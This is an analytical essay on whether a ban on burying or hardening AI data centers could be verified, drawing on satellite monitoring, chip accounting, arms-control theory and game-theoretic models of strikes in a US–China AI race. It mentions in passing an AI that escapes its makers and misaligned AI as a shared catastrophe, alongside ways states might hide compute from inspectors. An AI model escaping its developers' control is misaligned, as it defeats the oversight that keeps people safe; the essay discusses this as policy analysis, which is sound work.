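Epoch AI's database is probably the best public test of how much outsiders can learn about data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts usually hear of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a permit, and then look for it in satellite images. They recognize an AI data center by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

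The analysts estimate a data center's power from how much heat its cooling units can remove, which they judge by the size and number of the fans. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that this judgment could be wrong by a factor of two, but where the analysts had other evidence of a site's power, their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the figures based on that evidence. Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

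Such errors would matter for a site close to a treaty's power threshold, but not for deciding whether a gigawatt campus is in the open or under a hill.

Satellites are best at tracking construction, which is what verifying a ban on burial requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also indicate how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, while later ones show only the roof.

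When a government checks whether it could destroy a site, it also has the advantage of knowing its own weapons, which does not help it check AI capability. It has to learn where the site is, what lies above the chips and what defends them, but it does not have to understand the AI.

Finding unknown sites is harder. The Federation of American Scientists report warns that analysts may be unable to identify even very large data centers without knowing their locations beforehand, because the buildings can look too generic. This counts against the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centers. However, the warning applies to commercial images in visible light, and governments have better satellites. Heat might also reveal sites. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which would probably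 show useful signs of activity at a data center. But automated searches for data centers are still mostly hypothetical.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The project has grown quickly since November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched it with 13 American sites. The missing capacity is not necessarily hidden, because the analysts leave out most sites that opened before 2024 and give priority to large ones. They think the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A government with spies and a larger budget would surely do better, though outsiders cannot say how much.

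### How much less outsiders know about China

Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch AI covered in September 2026 were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of building. Chinese analysts can track American sites more easily, because American companies file permits that local governments often put online, and American newspapers report on construction.

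Analysts can find a data center and still be unsure how much computing power it holds, as with Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI used traces of motion on the cooling fans, water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside to judge that buildings there were running. The number of chips is less certain. The analysts inferred the types of chip partly from what was available at the time, and they assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were in use, the site would have the computing power of about 107,000 H100s instead of 81,000.

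The difference between 81,000 and 107,000 could decide whether China was complying with a limit on compute, but it hardly matters for a ban on burying data centers, because the buildings stand in the open at a known address.

Estimates for the whole country are much rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backward from demand and assumes that 20 percent of China's installed AI chips are running at any given moment, with a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the result by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Horinger's capacity, so this method could not reveal a missing data center of that size.

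### Accounting for the chips

Photographs of exposed data centers can't show whether a country also has hidden ones. To rule out hidden sites, a government has to account for all of the country's advanced chips. The number the country has made or imported, minus the number it has exported or scrapped, should equal the number at its declared sites. Any shortfall at those sites is either an error or a violation.

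Small errors in tracing chips can conceal large projects. If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can trace 98 percent of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for a site more than twice the size of Horinger. If the country has twice as many chips a year later and inspectors can still trace only 98 percent, 400,000 will be untraced.

New chips are the easiest to account for, since few factories make the most advanced ones. It is harder to account for chips that companies bought before anyone was counting, or that smugglers or resellers have moved. Owners also replace and discard old chips, and an inspector would want proof that the discarded ones no longer work. Scher and colleagues suggest finding existing chips through methods including supply chain records, mandatory reports, monitoring of electricity use, inspections on demand and whistleblowers. No single method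 would be enough, but a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

American sales records would also miss a growing share of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated performance. Washington would therefore need access to Chinese factories or very good intelligence about them. Huawei's output is still modest, however. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

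Chips abroad are another gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country without owning any chips there. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it imposes customer identification rules like those that banks follow.

Some agreements would require a more complete account of chips than others. Under the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose, a few missing racks would be a violation, while an agreement meant only to keep large projects within reach of attack could for now tolerate losing track of a few thousand chips. But its parties would need to know where the rest were at all times, which START I's displays of mobile missiles never showed.

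Even if a complete account showed that every site was vulnerable, the project as a whole might not be. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, mentions deliberate vulnerability as a way for the United States to reassure China. He adds that making American AI vulnerable enough would be difficult because there is so much of it, many of its parts duplicate one another, and private companies own most of it. China could confirm that it could destroy any single American data center and still doubt that it could destroy enough of them.

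### What a capability limit adds

A limit on capability needs the same account of chips and also a way to tell what the chips are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

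These checks are at different stages of readiness. Data centers could log their use if an agreement required it, but someone would have to make sure the logs were accurate and complete. Hardware attestation would go further by using cryptography to confirm what kind of work a chip has done without disclosing the details. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues still treated tamper-resistant mechanisms of this kind as something governments would have to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, since a robust check probably requires it. The inspectors would first establish whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest are further from being ready.

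Even perfect records would measure only how much computing took place, not how much progress it produced. Arnold says that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data are signs of progress that may matter as much as chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research by law. Enforcing that would require checking what scientists are working on, which is much harder than checking for excavators.

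Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Inspectors who see more can learn more secrets, so the owner tries to restrict them. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use it to demand more access. Better AI analysis does not solve this, because it helps inspectors find secrets as well as violations. Analysts who can tell from a log today only that a training run took place might be able to reconstruct the training method from it next year. The owner would then want to share less than it had promised.

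This problem is milder for satellite checks. Better analysis will extract more information from satellite images too, but an owner that has promised not to conceal its data centers cannot respond by covering them up.

Daley draws on the 1963 talks over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checks, and both countries went on testing underground. A ban on buried data centers might be a similar compromise, in which the two governments would restrict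 what they could see from above and continue their AI race inside the buildings.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general theory of this problem. Two rivals that build up their forces in step both pay for the weapons and may end up no safer, so they should usually be able to agree on something cheaper. Each may fear that the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, but the paper argues that states often refuse because the access that proves compliance also shows the rival how to attack.

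In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a war or an arms race. G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the watcher can offer enough to make compliance worthwhile when

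(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side multiplies the chance that cheating comes to light, which is certain if the cheating succeeds, by the most the cheat could lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 3, G = 10 and k = 0.5, the right side is 1.5 and the left side is 0.6 + 2.4τ. So τ, the watcher's chance of catching unfinished work in each period, must be at least 37.5 percent.

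The level of detection also has an upper limit, because more access teaches the watcher more that would help it in a war, and at some point it would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at 60 percent detection, the two states can agree on any level between 37.5 and 60 percent. If it comes at 30 percent, no agreement is possible. The model implies that a deal would always be possible if access never helped an attacker, however tempting it was to cheat.

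States avoid the upper limit if they can detect enough with their own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call such agreements closed deals, and those with inspectors open deals. The naval limits of 1922 were closed, because nobody could build a battleship in secret and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one before long. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly to hide how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

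Iraq is their most striking case. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programs was also responsible for his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not check for weapons without learning how to reach him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. US officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, but he no longer had them.

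Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites, and the two sides later settled on narrower inspections. The Americans also devised a sensor for one factory that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Hardware attestation would be a computing equivalent, if engineers can make it work.

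Coe and Vaynman probably claim too much when they argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because of this trade-off. Melvin Laird and David Packard changed their minds about missile defense limits when their forecasts of what Congress would fund changed, and the ABM Treaty involved no inspectors. But the theory fits the difference between the two kinds of AI limit well. A large tunnel takes years to dig, so λ is low and satellites may detect enough for a ban on burial to work as a closed deal. Owners can break a capability limit quickly and out of sight, so catching them would require an open deal, with inspectors working close to model weights, valuable algorithms and perhaps military projects.

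Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to limit. Military and civilian uses may look alike, so inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. A technology may also be used throughout the armed forces and the economy, so close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. They studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements failed for almost all of those with both features, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone". In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone.

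A ban on burial avoids part of the dead zone because it applies to every large AI data center, so nobody has to establish whether a buried one has civilian or military uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to identify military ones. That would have been far too expensive. A ban on underground data centers would cost companies little, since almost none build them, but limits on dispersal would cost them much more.

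### When exposure is the purpose

Coe and Vaynman treat information that helps an attacker as an unwanted side effect of inspection, but an agreement to keep data centers vulnerable is meant to provide it. A data center's address and the thickness of its roof are proof of compliance, and they also help an attacker target it. An owner that has already promised to stay exposed gives away little by confirming these facts, so for them the trade-off between transparency and security largely disappears.

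An inspector who enters a building to measure its roof might still learn about the site's air defenses or military customers, and some of that information could help in attacks on other targets. Negotiators would do better to arrange for as much as possible to be checked from outside, or before the roof is built.

The upper limit in the model also still applies, because the watcher must prefer keeping the agreement to attacking. The exposure has to make a strike worthwhile only if the owner makes a bid for superintelligence. Suppose a strike would do the watcher 50 units of harm, mostly through the risk of retaliation, and that it values stopping a bid for superintelligence at 200 units but wrecking an ordinary data center at only 10. A well-informed watcher would attack only to stop a bid, but one that could not tell the two cases apart would attack once it put the chance of a bid above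 about 21 percent.

Countries that promise to keep their data centers vulnerable therefore still need to know what each other's chips are computing, but they rely on spies instead of inspectors to find out. Spies do not need the owner's consent, which makes such an agreement easier to negotiate. But Arnold notes that there is a fine line between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing its secrets, and that either country might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Each country could easily find the other's exposed data centers, but would have to decide whether to leave them alone based on secret evidence that might be wrong.

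The ban on burial is the only part of either limit that governments could check mostly from space today. The table compares the two kinds of limit as a whole, using the earlier estimates of how fast a state could bury or disperse its compute.

| | Limit on hardening, hiding and dispersal | Limit on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival must see | Where every large group of chips is, and what covers and defends it | Where the chips are, what they are computing and how efficient the algorithms have become |
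| Intrusiveness | Low for known sites, higher for the chip records and inspections needed to rule out others | High, with lasting access to chips or their records |
| Warning time | Three years or more for new tunnels, perhaps six months for dispersal | Hours to months, because an owner can switch declared chips to forbidden work |
| Most likely undetected violation | A reserve of chips spread over sites too small to notice | Forbidden training or research that passes for permitted work at a declared site |

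## Incentives to sign, cheat and strike first

If a rival's data centers are exposed, an attack on them is more likely to work, which should discourage the rival from making a bid for dominance. But a government is also more tempted to attack exposed sites when it mistakenly thinks its rival is making such a bid. A small model helps to compare these effects and to show why the leader and the laggard in a race would value an agreement differently.

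### When a strike looks worthwhile

Suppose a state strikes when

q × s × L > c

Here q is the probability the state assigns to its rival reaching dominance, and s is the chance that a strike would prevent this. L is the loss the state would suffer under a dominant rival, and c is the harm it would risk by striking, mostly through retaliation and war. All the numbers in this section are illustrative.

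| | Exposed site | Hardened site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strike works (s) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss if the rival reaches dominance (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of striking (c) | 20 | 40 |
| A strike is worthwhile when q exceeds | 0.25 | Never (q would have to be 1.33) |

The hardened site costs more to strike because the attacker needs heavier weapons and runs a greater risk of a wider war.

The builder of an exposed site has to keep its rival's q below 0.25 to be safe, for example by holding off on an intelligence recursion. Even if the builder of a hardened site announced that it was about to win, its rival would lose more by attacking than by doing nothing. This is the basic argument for an agreement not to harden.

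Putting data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, lowers c. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state can instead place likely targets near civilians to make an attack seem more likely to escalate.

### Mistaken strikes

Governments can't observe q directly, so they have to estimate it from spies' reports, satellite pictures and guesses about algorithms. Arnold objects to MAIM on the grounds that such estimates can be badly wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

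Suppose a fully informed government would put q at 0.15. Striking an exposed site would avoid an expected loss of 12 but cause a loss of 20, so the government should not strike. But suppose its actual estimates follow a bell curve centered on 0.15. The table shows how often an estimate would exceed 0.25 and prompt a mistaken strike.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance in one review | Chance in at least one of four independent reviews |
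|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.10 | 16 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.15 | 25 percent | 69 percent |

Every figure in the table would be zero for a hardened site. Even for an exposed site, the figures are probably too high, because a sensible government would discount a single alarming report and the same analysts tend to repeat their errors from one review to the next.

A builder that knows about these errors cannot safely stop just short of 0.25. With a typical error of 0.10, it would have to hold the true q to about 0.05 to keep the chance of a mistaken strike at 2 percent per review. Exposure would therefore discourage a good deal of harmless AI work, unless the builder let its rival see enough to reduce the error. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win states the right to inspect, but Abecassis argues in his essay for MIRI that this is circular,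 because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In a March 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, made misperception one of their main objections to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

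The model only partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that any race would carry this danger. Any race can produce a false alarm, but the alarm leads to a strike only if a strike looks worthwhile. A ban on hardening is meant to keep strikes looking worthwhile.

### What a strike costs the builder

The RAND critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting AI development "would entail essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged, since the state loses its program either way.

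Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the builder, and its rival is certain to strike if the builder races. The strike fails 20 percent of the time, so racing is worth 20 on average, while halting is worth nothing. If the builder can lose only the project, it should race. It should halt only if the strike would do more than 20 of additional damage on average.

Critics argue that a builder loses as much by halting as by being attacked. This objection is strong for less severe attacks, such as a cyberattack that ruins one training run, because they might do very little additional damage. It is wrong for missile strikes, which a ban on hardening would keep possible. A bombed builder may find itself at war, and it loses chips and buildings that it could have kept for permitted work if it had halted.

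Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that races regardless. States can tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the rival toward safer ones. A rival that hardens its sites also has to use resources it could have put into research. They do not believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. These points are reasonable, but the first two defend MAIM only as a way to slow and steer a race, which falls short of the mutual assured malfunction it is named for.

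Mazarr's objection about credibility is harder to answer. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The quantitative model of strikes on data centers and chip suppliers has far fewer targets, only several dozen. But if Mazarr is right, s is low even when every site is in the open. A ban on burial would not raise s, though a limit on the number of large sites might. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was hit could prevent the attack.

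### Exposed bombers and exposed computers

In the 1950s the United States kept most of its nuclear bombers on a small number of air bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, argued that this was dangerous. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) rejected the view that nuclear weapons made deterrence automatic. His main point was that a country deters attack with the forces it would have left after a surprise attack, not the forces it has beforehand (summarized in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*).

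Thomas Schelling described how vulnerable forces make both sides afraid. Each government may want to attack because it thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to only because it has the same fear. To include this in the model, let f be the chance that the rival is about to attack, and let D be what a state saves by attacking first instead of second. The state now strikes when

(q × s × L) + (f × D) > c

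Suppose that D is 80 because whoever strikes first destroys most of the other side's bombers on the ground. With q at 0.15, the first term is 12, so a strike is worthwhile once f passes 0.10. The rival can do the same calculation, so it knows that its enemy may now attack. That raises the rival's own f, and the fear can grow until one side strikes.

For data centers, D should be close to zero. Destroying a rival's computers leaves its missiles intact, so the rival can still destroy the attacker's data centers. Since striking first doesn't protect a government's own sites, fear of an attack gives it little reason to attack. Exposed AI sites are therefore less dangerous in a crisis than exposed bombers, though a government may still strike because of q.

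The surviving missiles would not deter every state from such a strike. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook in chess to take the opponent's queen. A state that is losing the AI race might happily accept the destruction of its own data centers in return for the destruction of the leader's. To deter that state, the leader would have to threaten something other than AI, and that state might doubt that the leader would escalate so far.

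D rises from near zero if the data center helps its owner fight. An AI there might run missile defenses, protect military networks from hackers or direct weapons. Destroying it would partly disarm its owner, so the owner would have a reason to use its forces before losing the AI that guides them. If D rises to 40, a state with q at 0.15 will strike once it sees a 20 percent chance of being attacked. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up such military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

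An agreement could require governments to run AI for urgent military tasks in the small, listed bunkers that a limit on hardening might allow, away from the exposed sites. That would work only while those tasks needed no more than a few megawatts. If armed forces came to need gigawatts for AI, the two governments would have to choose between exposing part of their defenses and giving up the limit.

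### How bad would a rival's dominance be?

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks L is much smaller than MAIM's supporters assume. AI could overturn nuclear deterrence by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely, even with superintelligence.

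A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right against submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The threatened state could add decoys, randomize its movements or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A missile defense would face similar countermeasures, and a state could deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. By his reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

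If L is 20 instead of 100, a strike on an exposed site is not worthwhile even when q is 1, because it would avoid a loss of 16 but bring a loss of 20. The threat behind MAIM would then be empty, and an agreement to preserve that threat would have little purpose.

Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on how quickly a state with superintelligence could develop new weapons, more than on any particular weapon. In a paper on international security, OpenAI observes that no institution has experience with a century's worth of advances in military science every decade, and treats the survival of submarines as central to strategic stability. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, so his argument is more convincing for gradual change than for sudden change.

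Fearon's argument also leaves out loss of control. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might become a threat in their own right, and submarines would not deter an AI that had escaped its makers. A government that mainly feared loss of control could accept everything he says about nuclear weapons and still set L at 100.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Mueller thinks the fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible, and Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could make states quick to attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military benefits of its AI, though he concedes that companies seeking investment will keep doing so.

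### The case for hardening everything

Mazarr recommends the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

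If both countries hardened everything, they would prevent justified strikes as well as mistaken ones. Even with q at 0.9, a state would have no worthwhile way to attack a hardened project. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no state ever has a chance to seize complete dominance. In the model's terms, he thinks q is always low. If he is right, exposure would mostly cause accidents. But if an intelligence recursion can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, hardening removes the last means of stopping it.

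Both sides of this dispute are making forecasts about AI that Cold War history cannot settle. The promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes would also be hard to rely on. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he also wants hardening.

### The danger of starting to dig

Even if two hardened countries would be safer than two exposed ones, they would have to get through the construction period first. Suppose that q is 0.15 and the rival is content to wait. Then the builder starts to excavate. Once the shelter is finished, the rival will never have a worthwhile strike again, so it has to consider what the builder will do afterward. Let h be the chance that the builder means to make a bid from inside the shelter, which would raise q to 0.5. The rival's estimate becomes

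q = 0.15 + (0.35 × h)

This exceeds 0.25 when h exceeds about 29 percent. The AI project is no further along than the week before, but the rival now has a reason to bomb the exposed data center while it still can.

| q when digging starts | Suspicion (h) at which a strike is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 percent |
| 0.15 | 29 percent |
| 0.24 | 4 percent |

Hardening is therefore safest while the race is not yet close, so a government that agrees with Mazarr should start hardening soon. The danger is greatest when the builder is near a breakthrough, which is also when it most wants protection.

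Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity" was an argument of this kind. The same reasoning appears in the novel *Alas, Babylon*, where the Soviet Union decides to attack partly because it believes its superiority is only temporary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discusses the novel as an example of how people imagined nuclear war starting.

Slow construction has an advantage: the rival does not have to strike as soon as construction begins. A large tunnel takes years to build, so the rival can protest, demand inspections and wait until the shelter is nearly ready. But if neither side gives way, the pressure to attack grows as the opening date approaches.

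An agreement should make digging rarer, but it would also make each violation more likely to start a war. Without an agreement, a government that starts a bunker might only be worried about Iran or Russia, so its rival could reasonably think a bid for dominance unlikely. If the government had promised not to dig, the same excavation would look like preparation for such a bid. This is a good reason to include temporary exceptions and a commission where governments can explain themselves.

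### Who would sign

The country that is ahead gives up more by signing. If the United States leads, an agreement limits it to a pace that keeps China's q below 0.25, whereas it could run a hardened project as fast as it liked. China's projects might give Washington a q of only 0.05, so China would give up little for now by leaving them exposed, and it would keep a way to stop the United States.

The value of this leverage depends on whether China could use it against American sites, which are more numerous and distant. If a Chinese strike had only a 20 percent chance of success, it would not be worthwhile at any q, even against exposed sites. Barnett and Scher write that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other. Identical promises by the two countries would not meet that condition. China might insist that the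 United States also limit the number of its sites, which would require Washington to give up much more.

China may not want the leverage. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach the frontier first, then copy what they build and put it to better use. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe the competition as gradual, with no approaching moment of defeat. However, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that falling behind can make them more willing to attack.

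The leader could still have reasons to sign. It might doubt that its lead would last, have no plans to build bunkers anyway, or fear an attack while it was building them. It could also demand something in return. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

The leader could also try to reduce L by convincing its rival that it would not abuse its dominance. If L falls to 50, the threshold for striking an exposed site doubles to 0.5, and the leader can go considerably further before it risks a strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that such reassurance is difficult when a rival is very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it, but could work well when the rival is unsure. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would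 still bind the United States after it had won. He mentions the possibility of writing into an AI's basic instructions that it must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a replacement without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept so strict a limit.

Mueller counts deliberate vulnerability as a form of reassurance, but his first recommendation is to reduce vulnerabilities that might invite an attack. He points out that a state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability. An American president who signed such an agreement would have to explain why the country was leaving its most valuable computers open to Chinese missiles, and could not say that China was giving up as much.

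### The temptation to cheat

The obvious way to cheat is to leave the declared data centers exposed and build another one in secret. Delaney warns that each side is under pressure to break the agreement first if it isn't confident that the others are complying.

A secret site does not prevent a strike, because a rival that does not know about it will still attack the declared sites when q passes 0.25. The cheat will lose those sites, and its project will survive only if the hidden site can complete it alone. To prevent the attack, the cheat would have to let its rival suspect that the hidden site exists. If the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden site that could complete the project, s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.5. At 75 percent, no strike is worthwhile.

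Suspicion of a hidden site makes an attack look useless whether or not the site exists. A government that complied fully might therefore let rumors of a secret bunker spread. Its rival might then leave the agreement or build a real bunker of its own.

Skeptics of arms control think China would certainly cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They also think China favors limits because it wants to slow everyone else while it catches up. They would instead deny China chips and other technology and have the United States move as fast as possible.

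Dodge and Hochberg's point about courts has some force, since American companies would find it hard to hide a large project from regulators, employees and reporters. They also argue that inspectors cannot check AI because the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, a phishing campaign. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument.) This is a good objection to limits on what AI may do, but it is weaker against a ban on burial, because a tunnel's function does not change so quickly. The Soviet record is also more mixed than they suggest, since Moscow eventually dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar.

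Skeptics have a stronger case when it comes to dispersed or hidden chips, because moving chips leaves no excavation to photograph. The United States could sign a ban on burying data centers without much trust in China, but it would need far more trust, or far better records of chips, to sign a limit on dispersal.

### What the game theorists find

Several formal studies from 2025 and 2026 analyze the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models it as a game between two identical players. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, because neither player then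 gains by racing while the other holds back.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion by assuming the race is already under way. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. A simple example shows why the size of the catastrophe then stops mattering. Suppose the first player to deploy the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning 100 and a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other player gets nothing if the first player wins.

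| What happens | Average result if a catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Average result if it costs each 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The state deploys first | −230 | −2,930 |
| Its rival deploys first | −300 | −3,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 70 in both columns, so a player that is sure its rival will deploy gains by deploying first, however bad the catastrophe would be. In Tan's full model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

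The bottom row explains why Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful. A player that expects its rival to hold back would lower its payoff from 0 to −230 by deploying. The two studies differ mainly in what each player expects the other to do. A credible threat of sabotage could help, because a government that knows it can stop its rival has less reason to assume that the rival will deploy. This is a better argument for exposed data centers than the comparison with mutual assured destruction, although the government could also strike by mistake.

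Tan would rather change the payoffs. In the example, going first would bring no advantage if the winner had to share the prize equally. He also finds that verifying AI research slows the race during development but makes the final breakout less stable, unless the players share the prize.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND study published in June, comes closest to modeling MAIM. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of preemptive strikes, and each addition strengthens the incentives to compete. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier in game theory. Conditions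 for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

Root's equilibrium partly supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that mutual sabotage is the default. But they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states, while in Root's basic game the states carry out the sabotage and end up worse off. Each of these results follows from payoffs that the modeler chose, so none is a forecast. In all of them, fear of a shared disaster can support cooperation only if each government has some reason to think the other will stop.

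### Planning to intervene

Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. He does not call for strike plans, and he also wants diplomatic channels with China on the subject. Delaney does include contingency war plans in his list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. The plans would give better options to leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's project.

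Good plans would raise s, the chance of success against an exposed site, and lower c, the cost of a strike. If planning raises s from 0.8 to 0.9 and cuts c from 20 to 15, the threshold for striking falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. With a true q of 0.15 and a typical error of 0.10, the chance of a mistaken strike in one review rises from 16 percent to 43 percent. China would presumably learn of some of the preparations and want to bury its data centers sooner.

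An exercise carries less of this risk than a war plan, and it might show that a strike would accomplish less than its advocates expect. If officials learned that s was closer to 0.3 than 0.8, they would have less reason to attack in a panic or to negotiate for exposed data centers.
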